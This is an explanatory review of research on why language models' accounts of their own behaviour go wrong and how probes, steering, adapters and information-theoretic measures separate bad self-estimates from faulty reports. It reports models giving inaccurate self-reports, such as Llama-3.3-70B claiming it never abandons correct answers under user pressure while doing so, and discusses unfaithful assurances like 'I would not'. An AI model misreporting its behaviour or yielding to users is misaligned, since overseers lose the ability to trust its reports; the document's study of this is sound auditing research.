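# Telling inaccurate self-prediction from faulty self-report in AI systems

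## Where a model's account of its own behaviour can go wrong

People who build or test large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, want to know how a model will behave in situations that are hard to test. One quick method is to ask the model. Its answer is a self-report, a description, in words or numbers, of its own behaviour or states. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct answer if the user insisted on a different one. It answered 0%, but when tested it did abandon correct answers, at rates that varied with the subject of the question.

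A model may give a wrong self-report like this because it has no good estimate of its own behaviour, or because it has a good estimate somewhere in its computations but its answer fails to convey it. The transcript alone cannot show which happened. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, a model that sincerely reports a second-hand picture of itself can produce the same words as one that consistently misreports. Researchers therefore look for other evidence, much of it from inside the model.

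### From the behaviour to the report

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text passes through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B, an open model discussed below). Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, using the lists from the layer before. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The activations are specific to the current text, so only the weights carry over from one conversation to the next. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they determine how each layer turns its input into output.

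A model usually performs a behaviour in one conversation and is asked about it in another. For example, it may give way to an insistent user in one conversation and be asked in a separate one how often it would give way. No activations carry over from the first conversation to the second, so the model has to produce its self-report afresh, using only its weights and the wording of the question.

The path from behaviour to report has three stages. First, something in the acting run drives the behaviour. Second, the activations of the asking run may contain information about that behaviour. If they do, that information is the model's internal estimate. An internal estimate of what the model would do in a given situation is a self-prediction. Third, a process called the readout turns an internal estimate into the words of a report.

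Suppose a model gives way on 40% of chemistry questions but answers 0% when asked how often it does so. If its activations during that run encode an estimate of "almost never", the readout has worked and the error is an inaccurate self-prediction. If they encode an estimate close to 40%, the estimate is sound and the error is a faulty self-report. Both errors can occur at once and even cancel out, so a correct answer does not prove that either the estimation or the readout works.

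The way models learn makes inaccurate self-predictions unsurprising. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) stresses that a model does not observe its own internal states during training. For example, ordinary training never shows a model which token it ranked third most likely at a certain word, although this is an exact fact about its own computation. Geiping had to train models specially before they could answer such questions. Blandfort and Pawar argue that neither pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, nor the later tuning to human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of how it tends to behave.

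Blandfort and Pawar sort failures of the readout by whether the model is trying to convey what it has accessed. If it is, information can still get lost because the model cannot express it, the required answer format has no room for it, or training has instilled a habit of answering in a certain way. If it is not, the model either declines to answer or substitutes something else for the estimate. Models seem to report especially poorly in numbers. *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the confidence models state clusters in a narrow high range and agrees only weakly to moderately with the probabilities they assign to their tokens.

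Errors can also arise from causes unrelated to what the model knows or says. The researcher may word the question badly or measure the behaviour with too few samples. Blandfort and Pawar count eight links between a model's disposition and the score the experimenter records. Two of these are the model's access to information about itself and its expression of that information in an answer. An experimenter has to rule out the other six before attributing an error to either of them.

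### Ways of looking inside

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how one can trace a model's sound estimate up to the point where it disappears. The estimate is of whether an argument is valid rather than of the model's own behaviour, but researchers use the same tools to study self-reports. The experiment gave a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, 1,200 candidate conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions had been made invalid by a single change of meaning.

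They then trained a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to estimate a quantity from a model's activations. The model's answers did not separate valid conclusions from spoiled ones, but the probe could use the activations at layer 18 to tell them apart, even in arguments whose logical structure was not in its training data. Given one valid and one spoiled conclusion, it scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

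Villuri and colleagues then compared the model's logits for YES and NO. The gap between them also ranked valid conclusions above spoiled ones, about 89 times in 100, so information about validity was still present in the last computation before the answer. But YES scored higher than NO for every conclusion, including the spoiled ones, so a model that always picks the higher-scoring of the two words will always answer YES.

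With a method called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion from activations to word probabilities at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough idea of which word the model would output based on its processing up to that layer. If a word is prominent there but missing from the answer, that suggests a later step removed it.

Probes and the logit lens only observe a model's activations, which limits what one can conclude from them. Villuri and colleagues repeat an old warning from the probing literature that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode. Steering goes further by changing the activations. The experimenter adds a direction to them, which is a fixed list of numbers that represents some concept or tendency. This strengthens or weakens what the direction represents, and the experimenter checks whether the answer changes.

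The remaining tool is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, but researchers often leave the original weights alone and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights (usually of a kind called LoRA). They can then switch off the adapter, in whole or layer by layer, to find out where in the model the new learning is stored.

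### Two cases that the split hides

The distinction between a bad estimate and a bad readout applies only if the model has made an estimate. Sometimes the information that drives a behaviour never becomes active when the model answers a question about that behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that this is the usual situation for general tendencies. They think a rate such as "gives way on 40% of chemistry questions" is in the weights "only procedurally". The weights determine how the model responds to each question, and the 40% emerges when someone counts the responses, so no single run would contain the figure. They offer this as an interpretation, which could be tested by training a probe to predict an open model's own rates from its activations while it answers. Success would suggest that the information is present but the model does not report it. Failure would be some evidence, though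 not proof, that the information is absent.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement), but its reports agreed with its choices at only 0.25. This agreement between a self-report and the behaviour it describes is called faithfulness, and it rose to 0.83 with more training on choices alone.

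Atkinson and colleagues then built further adapters on the early and late versions and looked at which layers mattered for each task. In the faithful models, the adapter's influence on both the choice and the report peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, its influence on the report again peaked at layer 38, but its influence on the choice peaked at layer 49. They guess that the existing machinery for putting things into words can only use preferences represented in early enough layers.

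Under the definitions above, if information stays inactive in the run where the model is asked about itself, the failure is inaccurate self-prediction, because an internal estimate has to be present in that run's activations. Someone who counts everything the weights encode as part of the model's knowledge would call it faulty self-report, because the weights encode the preferences but the model fails to report them. The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues doesn't settle which kind of failure occurred. It measured how much each part of the adapter affects the output, so the preference might be absent from that run's activations, or it might arise there at layer 49, too late to shape the report, which would be a fault in the readout.

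The split also hides the case where the model has no estimate of itself and answers from general knowledge of AI assistants. Training data contains a great deal about how such assistants behave. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same 0% when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "a capable AI assistant" instead of about itself. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler example in which a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own workings. The answer can also come from the text around the question. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on the activations of three open models and found that example answers from the wrong source pulled the models' reports towards those examples.

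A generic answer counts as inaccurate self-prediction, because the model has no better prediction to report. The label is slightly awkward, since the model made no prediction about itself, and the generic answer will be right where all assistants behave alike. Some writers prefer to call such an answer a confabulation, meaning a plausible self-report that makes no use of the state it claims to describe. That term places the fault in the report. Which term fits better depends on whether one is asking what the model lacks or what is wrong with its claim.

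A harder dispute concerns what counts as an estimate. The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used steering to plant a "pain" state in models. A probe could read the state at the point where the model forms its report, but the models did not report it until the experimenters trained an adapter to do so. This is a faulty readout on the broad definition of an internal estimate used here, but the experimenters decline to call it one. They argue that a probe may pick up a signature that the model does not treat as a state of its own, and that some earlier computation may have kept the representation needed for a report from forming. Lindsey's criteria for introspection also support a narrower definition, because they require the model to recognise its state internally before putting it into words. Under that definition, the same data would show fewer faulty readouts and more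 missing estimates.

### People asked about themselves

Psychologists had already found this problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position, and virtually all denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, some with a particular descriptive passage and some without it. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, but its readers said it had, and students who had not seen it predicted almost the same effect that its readers reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general theories of cause and effect that an outsider shares. Such explanations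 are close to a language model's generic answers. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, so even their most famous case could be partly a fault of reporting. Later work has narrowed their conclusion. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found in five studies that people were often highly accurate about how they had weighed the attributes of their options, though accuracy varied considerably between people. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

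### Why it matters which fault it is

The two faults call for different repairs. In the logic experiment, the logits already contained the verdict, so Villuri and colleagues could raise accuracy from 50% to 81% by fitting one number that shifted the point at which the model switches from NO to YES. Putting four worked examples in the prompt worked about as well. When the verdict is in the activations but not the logits, they say a repair needs access to the model's internals, and when no probe can find the verdict, they expect no repair to work. By the same reasoning, a better question, another answer format or a correction for a known bias can improve a self-report only if the model already has a good estimate of its behaviour. Otherwise, these changes only produce a neater guess, and either the model would first have to acquire the knowledge, perhaps from a record of its past behaviour,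 or the evaluator would have to go back to measuring the behaviour directly.

The two faults also give different reasons to distrust a model that says "I would not". Blandfort and Pawar advise against taking any comfort from that statement. If the fault is an inaccurate self-prediction, the model may already be reporting its prediction faithfully. More faithful reporting would not help an auditor, because the statement carries little information about the model. If the fault is in the report, the model's activations hold a better answer than the one it gave. The auditor then has to ask what in the training caused this discrepancy, and whether it also affects the model's other assurances. But a probe on the asking run could recover an estimate missing from the model's answer.

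## How the error at each stage is measured

B is the behaviour, S the internal estimate and R the report. For example, B could be whether a model refuses a certain request. When the model is asked "Would you refuse this?", S is the information about B in its activations and R is its answer. Information theory measures how much information one quantity gives about another, so the losses at both stages can be measured in the same unit, bits.

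### Information lost on the way to the report

The entropy H(B) is the uncertainty about the behaviour before anyone looks at S or R. If the model refuses a share p of the requests,

H(B) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit for a model that refuses half the requests and 0.08 bits for one that refuses one in a hundred. The mutual information I(B;S) is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces this uncertainty, and I(B;R) is the reduction from knowing the report. H(B) then divides into three parts:

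- what the estimate lacks: H(B) − I(B;S)
- what the readout loses: I(B;S) − I(B;R)
- what reaches the report: I(B;R)

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 500. In separate conversations, a researcher shows it each request and asks whether it would refuse. A probe on the activations in these conversations predicts the behaviour with 90% accuracy, but the model's answers are only 60% accurate. If the errors are symmetric, so that the probe misses 50 refusals and predicts 50 that did not happen, a predictor with error rate e carries 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy formula with e in place of p. This gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for the probe and 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits for the answers. If the probe captures S, the estimate lacks 0.469 bits, the readout loses 0.502, and 0.029 reach the report. The two losses are about equal, although accuracy falls by 10 points at the first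 stage and by 30 at the second.

A less accurate model can also convey more information. A model that always answers "no" would be right half the time here and convey no information. One that was right only 10% of the time would convey 0.531 bits, because a listener who knew this could reverse every answer.

The division assumes that R depends on B only through S, so once S is known, the report adds no information about the behaviour. The report therefore cannot contain more information about B than S does, and the readout loss is never negative. We can check this assumption in the example. The probe predicts refusal for 500 requests, of which the model refuses 450 and accepts 50. If the assumption holds, the model should answer "I would refuse" for 62.5% of the requests in each group. If it gives that answer more often for the 450, it is using information the probe missed.

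The assumption holds almost by definition for the activations of the asking run as a whole, because the model computes its answer from them. But a probe reads only some of those activations, and the report may draw on others. Geiping reviews a similar objection, that a model could report a state accurately without depending on it, by forming a parallel structure that happens to match it. The estimate may also have several components. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) could predict both a model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities from the same activations. The two measures overlapped only partly, so a probe trained on one would miss some of the information in the other.

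Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they ask whether an animal uses the information in its neurons to make a choice. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) proposes a measure called intersection information, the part of the encoded information that also informs the choice. With the behaviour in place of the stimulus and the report in place of the choice, the formula is

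intersection information = min{SI(R : {B; S}), SI(B : {S; R})},

where SI(X : {Y; Z}) is the information about X that Y and Z share. It can be no larger than I(B;S). If I(B;R) is larger than the intersection information, the difference is information that the report contains but does not share with the measured estimate. The measure is still statistical, so it cannot prove that the report was computed from S.

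A simpler method is to compare the probe with the model's output case by case. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) calls a case an "externalization failure" when the probe is right and the output is wrong, and "latent absent" when both are wrong. In its experiments, 32% of cases were externalization failures and 18% were latent absent. Average accuracy was 66% for the probe and 50% for the output. If the probe and output were statistically independent, these accuracies would produce rates of 33% and 17%, so the counts add little to the two accuracies.

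### Ordering and level

When a model reports on a general tendency, it usually gives a rate for each of several situations. Such a report can rank the situations correctly and still be wrong about every rate. Suppose a model gives way to insistent users on 20% of history questions, 40% of chemistry questions and 60% of law questions, but reports 0%, 20% and 40%. The report correctly identifies law as the model's weakest area, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model ever gives way on history questions.

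Let yᵢ be the measured rate in situation i, pᵢ the reported rate, ȳ and p̄ their averages, and n the number of situations. The Pearson correlation shows how well the reported rates rise and fall with the measured ones:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The signed bias measures the level:

bias = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ).

In the example, r is 1 and the bias is −0.20. Blandfort and Pawar use both measures and add the mean absolute error, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the signed bias. If a model reports the same rate everywhere, the correlation is undefined, and they count it as zero. They collected the reports with no randomness in word choice but measured most behaviours with some randomness. They accept that this mismatch could shift the level of the reports, but they don't think it affects the ordering.

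Even a perfect report will not correlate perfectly with behaviour that a researcher has measured from a few samples. If a model gives way 40% of the time and the researcher tries 20 questions, the measured rate will be off by more than 10 points about a quarter of the time. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite this noise. It follows from the reliability, which is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same rates:

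noise ceiling = √reliability.

The ceiling is higher than the reliability because a perfect prediction contains no noise, whereas both repeated measurements do. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a report that correlates at 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar simulate the repeated measurements, drawing 300 pairs of artificial results from each set of measured rates and sample sizes. They discard any combination of model and evaluation whose reliability is below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. The simulation starts from rates that already contain noise, so it may set the ceiling slightly too high.

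For yes-or-no reports, signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes a similar distinction between sensitivity and response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the answers separate requests the model refuses from requests it accepts. The response criterion, c, is how much evidence it takes before the model answers "yes, I would refuse". A "yes" is a hit if the model does refuse and a false alarm if it does not. Then

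d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means a reluctance to say "yes".

In the refusal example, d′ is 2.56 for the probe and 0.51 for the model's answers, and c is 0 for both. A second model might also refuse 500 requests and be right 60% of the time, but answer "yes" to 100 of the requests it refuses and to none of the others. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, d′ is 2.25 and c is 1.97. The second model's answers separate the two kinds of request almost as well as the probe does, but it answers "yes" far too rarely. Lowering the threshold could correct most of its errors but would not make the first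 model more accurate.

If the researcher can see the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", the difference between their logarithms can serve as a graded score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one, and

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses this version to compare probes with models' judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. He points out that a bias towards one answer shifts the criterion, c, equally for all texts, so it cannot make d′ negative. A negative d′ means that the evidence behind the answer is in reverse order, which changing the threshold cannot fix. To test whether the theory fits a model, he reverses the order of the answer options or tells the model what share of the texts an AI wrote, either of which should change c but not d′.

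Missing answers can distort any of these measures. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. The share of uninterpretable answers rose as the disturbance grew stronger, so dropping those answers changed the estimates of how well some models detected it.

### What a probe's score measures

The 90% in the refusal example is the probe's accuracy, and the division between the two losses depends on treating it as a measure of S. This accuracy may be too low because the probe can miss information. A linear probe, the most common kind, can find only information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals at the layer and token the researcher chose. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence that the information is absent. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*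 (2026) also warns that the way a model has to express a judgment can disrupt a readout from its activations, so the probe and the answer may fail together. In all these cases, the researcher would wrongly attribute a fault in the readout to the estimate.

One partial remedy is to try several kinds of probe, as *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) does with three. Another is to run a positive control by testing the probe on information known to be in the activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) requires such controls for any claim about what a model represents before it acts.

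The score may also be too high because the probe works out the answer itself. Sion notes that a deterministic model's activations contain only information already in its input. A sufficiently flexible probe can therefore recover anything computable from the prompt. In the refusal example, the researcher trains the probe on records of what the model did. The activations surely encode the topic of each request, and the probe can learn from the records that this model refuses requests about explosives. It would then predict refusals well even if nothing in the asking run connected explosives with refusing. In that case, the 0.502 bits that the readout seemed to lose would never have been available to the readout in that form.

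Finally, the probe may read information that the model does not use. This information is part of S under the broad definition of an internal estimate but not under the narrower one, and the bits alone do not determine which definition applies.

### Controls for probes

Text-only predictors test whether the probe's accuracy can be matched without the activations. Laubrock gave simple classifiers either the short sequences of letters and words in each text or 14 surface statistics, such as word length and punctuation. He also trained a probe on the average of the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. *Excess Separability* calls for the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. If such a classifier predicted refusals with 88% accuracy in the example, the probe's 90% would be poor evidence of an internal estimate. The classifier's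 accuracy would not show that the model lacks one, because the model could have learned the same pattern.

A tougher comparison uses another model's activations. The second model reads the same questions, and the researcher trains a probe on its activations to predict the first model's behaviour. If this works equally well, the original probe probably relies on features of the requests that any similar model would encode. This comparison has little power where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to one model with the formula

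model-specific share = 1 − (r_others / noise ceiling)²,

where r_others is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 0.44. They regard it as an upper bound on what a model could know about itself, since some stable quirks may be impossible for it to report.

Shuffled labels reveal a probe that can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang introduced a version of this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, trained the probe to predict these labels, and defined

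selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task.

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may simply have memorised its examples. Selectivity is an imperfect check, though, because it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the same probes read a randomised model. An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which is lower when the probe can learn the task easily. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a comparison by Voita and Titov in which accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, while the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Neither measure detects a probe that works out the behaviour from the prompt, because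 shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the prompts.

Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on shows whether it has learned more than patterns specific to one set of prompts. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a reply, such as its length, before the model had written any of it, and tested them on prompts from a different dataset. Their probes read the acting run, but a researcher studying a self-report needs to do the same test on the asking run.

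The researcher has to intervene to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads. If the readout uses the probed direction, steering along it should change the report more than steering equally far along other directions. Laubrock compared each direction with 100 controls, half of them random directions and half differences between random groups of texts of the same kind. Even a clear effect doesn't show whether steering changed the estimate or the rule that turns the estimate into an answer. Kumaran and colleagues separated these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the pathways that could have produced it. Steering affected whether a model declined to answer, and they attributed 67% of that effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule.

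Researchers can also remove a direction and see whether this worsens the report more than removing random directions does. But the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Researchers can train a new probe after the removal to check whether any of the information is left.

### What each fault predicts

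Some tests need only the model's answers. The researcher can rephrase the question or pose a forced choice, such as "In which of these two situations would you be more likely to give way?" A forced choice doesn't require the model to give a number or report an unflattering rate. The researcher can also use a generic-subject question, which is about capable AI assistants in general.

The table shows the pattern to expect if only one fault is present and the probe has passed its controls. Real cases will often involve more than one fault. For example, a model whose information stays inactive may also fall back on a generic answer. The steering row refers to a direction that represents the estimate in the asking run. If the estimate is wrong, a probe trained on behaviour may not find that direction, and the researcher may have to derive it from the model's answers.

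| Test | Inaccurate estimate | Faulty readout | Information inactive when asked | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the behaviour | Predicts it poorly | Predicts it well, and better than text-only and other-model controls | Fails on the asking run but works on the acting run | Works only where the model is typical; another model's activations do as well |
| Rephrased questions | Same errors in most wordings | Accuracy changes with wording or answer format | No gain, unless the model works through an actual case | Same answer in most wordings |
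| Forced choices | Same mistakes in ordering | Ordering improves if the fault is a bias or trouble with numbers | No gain | Ordering fits other models about as well |
| Generic-subject questions | Answer can differ from the self-report | Answer misses model-specific behaviour that the probe finds | No clear prediction | Similar ordering, perhaps at a different level |
| Steering the estimate | Report follows | Report stays put or moves the wrong way; if the fault is only a bias, it follows but stays shifted | Report changes once the experimenter adds the missing information | Answers about the model and about assistants in general move together |

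## Predicting a single response

The easiest self-report to check is a model's prediction of its reply to a single prompt. A researcher shows the model the prompt and asks for a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character or whether it picks option B or D. The model must answer immediately, without writing the reply first. In a separate conversation, the researcher gives the model the prompt by itself, with no randomness in word choice, and compares the actual reply with the prediction.

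*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asks models to predict a property of their reply, such as its second character, because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the question, respond to the prompt as usual and be right without predicting anything. If the prompt is "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and the model would reply "Togo", the correct second character is "o", and the model has to do more than respond as usual to give that answer.

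### Training models on facts about themselves

Binder and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They collected each model's replies to prompts from six datasets, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries or colours, and dilemmas about wealth and power. From these replies they made about 30,000 questions and answers about properties such as the first word, the second character or whether a number was even, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested it on the same properties using prompts from six other datasets, such as animal sequences and unfinished story sentences, for which it had never seen the answers.

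Before this training, the models were poor at predicting their own behavior. Always guessing the most common answer to each type of question would have been about as accurate. In the version published in 2025, Binder and colleagues report that accuracy rose after training from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

Refusals explain part of the low starting score. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as an error, so these models couldn't score much above 50%, however good their estimates were. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes another obstacle, models not realising that the question is about their own reply. If a user called Annie asks a model how it would respond to "Hi, my name is Eliza", the model may ask whether she wants to be called Eliza.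 Training on 30,000 correctly answered questions would remove both obstacles, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to take the test.

The training could also have taught the models general facts about their habits, which another model could learn from the same examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues used cross-prediction, in which they trained a second model on those examples to predict the first. GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies with 31.8% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for Llama itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o's replies with 36.6% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself. If one model were simply better at the task, it should have been more accurate in both comparisons. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an accuracy only 0.8 percentage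 points higher than that of the model trained to predict it.

The trained models also learned about how likely each property of a reply was, although their training answers gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated model would give "a" a 70% probability of being the second character. When Llama predicted the second character of animal names, the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 afterwards. The outside predictor's gap was still 21.3 points. Llama's advantage was less clear for multiple-choice answers and ethical choices.

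### Changing the behaviour

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change its behaviour. The new training data included no questions about hypothetical replies. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o replied to prompts outside the 1,000. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

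The size of the effect depended on the property. Predictions about ethical choices matched the new behaviour in 76.0% of cases and the old behaviour in 24.0%. An ethical choice has only two possible answers, so on these prompts any prediction that doesn't match the new reply must match the old one, and random guessing would score 50%. For the third character of the reply, the figures were only 24.9% and 18.3%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. When the researchers used many more than 1,000 replies, the models began to lose the ability to predict their own behaviour.

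GPT-4o's predictions tended to follow its new behaviour. If it had merely memorised a description of its habits, they should have stuck to the old behaviour, so the result suggests that the predictions depend at least partly on the weights that produce the behaviour. This evidence is indirect. Binder and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could work out the changed replies from the 1,000 examples, but they did not train a second model to test this.

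### Running the reply internally

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. If a model were asked for the second character of its reply to "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", it would first run part of the computation that normally produces the reply. Its middle layers would compute "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u" without the model ever writing out "Fuji".

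If this is right, the model computes its estimate afresh when asked, using the same weights that would produce the reply, and those weights contain no stored fact such as "I would say Fuji here". The readout is the layers that turn "Fuji" into "u". This would explain why the predictions changed when the behaviour did, since new weights would produce a new simulated reply. It would also explain the calibration, because a model normally assigns probabilities to several words at once when it computes a reply.

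Self-simulation could also explain why the models failed on longer replies. Binder and colleagues asked them whether a film review they would write would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, and how long their reply would be. The models did no better than a baseline of always guessing the most common answer. When asked about the review, a model has to answer before writing any of it. It may be able to work out a first word in a single pass through its layers, but probably not a whole review. Even after training, GPT-4o could not beat the baseline on the third word of its reply.

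This account, on which the estimate is missing for long replies, may not hold for every property. Dong and colleagues used probes to test whether the acting run already contains information about the length of the coming reply. If it does, a model that cannot say how long its reply would be may be failing to activate that information when asked, or failing to read it out. Predicting the length wouldn't necessarily require simulating the whole reply.

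Even if the model predicts its response by simulating itself, it is also unclear what the fine-tuning changed. The question quotes the prompt, so even a model without this fine-tuning processes "Near the summits of Mount" and computes likely next words at that point, as it does with any text. "Fuji" may therefore already be in its activations, and the fine-tuning would only have trained the readout to use it. That is less likely when the quoted prompt is a multiple-choice question, because the text after a quoted question need not be its answer. In that case, the fine-tuning may have trained the model to start a simulation it would not otherwise run. A researcher could apply the logit lens to a Llama model without this fine-tuning while it processes the question. If the future reply were visible but the prediction were still wrong, the fault would be in the readout.

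Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, which is information about itself that an outsider with the same data lacks. But they deny that it would be introspection in the strong sense, which they think requires the model to represent its own states as its own states. To locate an error, it is enough that the run in which the model is asked for its prediction contains the estimate.

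A model would not need to simulate itself internally if it could actually run itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models can call their own API to send the hypothetical prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and read the reply, so they observe a response instead of estimating it. Binder and colleagues similarly note that, for their own tasks, running the model would always be easier than asking it to predict its response.

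### Predictors that resemble the model

The outside predictors in Binder and colleagues' experiments differed greatly from the models they predicted. OpenAI and Meta train their models on different data, and GPT-4o may be bad at predicting Llama simply because it is unlike Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models of varying similarity. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, some of which differed only in their random starting weights.

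Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that were otherwise almost identical. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between the sentences S₁ and S₂ directly, from the probability it assigned to each as a piece of text:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked the model, with eight different prompts, which sentence was better English or whether a given sentence was acceptable. Each prompt called for the answer "1" or "2". When both sentences appeared in the prompt, they asked once with S₁ first (prompt p₁) and once with S₂ first (p₂), and averaged:

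ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)].

If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's ΔDirect. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, so the models evidently understood the prompts. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a comparison, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was also no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a nearly identical model that had started from a different random seed.

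In the second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a text. The texts were Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words, with 1,000 items of each. The nonsense and random sequences have no right answer, so models could not agree on them merely because they all knew it. Song and colleagues again found that similar models predicted each other better, and that a model predicted itself no better than expected from its similarity to itself.

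### What the string probabilities add

The direct measure removes several doubts about the source of an error. Researchers usually estimate behaviour from a limited number of replies, but here they can calculate the model's preference exactly for every item. ΔMeta also uses the probabilities of both answers, not just the answer the model would give. A simple bias towards one answer, like the constant YES in Villuri and colleagues' experiment, therefore can't explain Song and colleagues' low correlations.

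The asking run probably contains some of the relevant information too, because the prompt includes the sentences and the model computes next-word probabilities as it reads them. The question comes first and can change these probabilities, so they are not quite the ones behind ΔDirect. The model may also fail to carry them forward to the point where it answers. Still, some estimate of ΔDirect is likely to be present under the broad definition of an internal estimate, which would make the low correlation mostly a fault of the readout. One could check this by training a probe on the activations just before the answer and seeing whether it recovers the model's own ΔDirect better than another model's. Song and colleagues, who measured only outputs, conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge that sets the probabilities.

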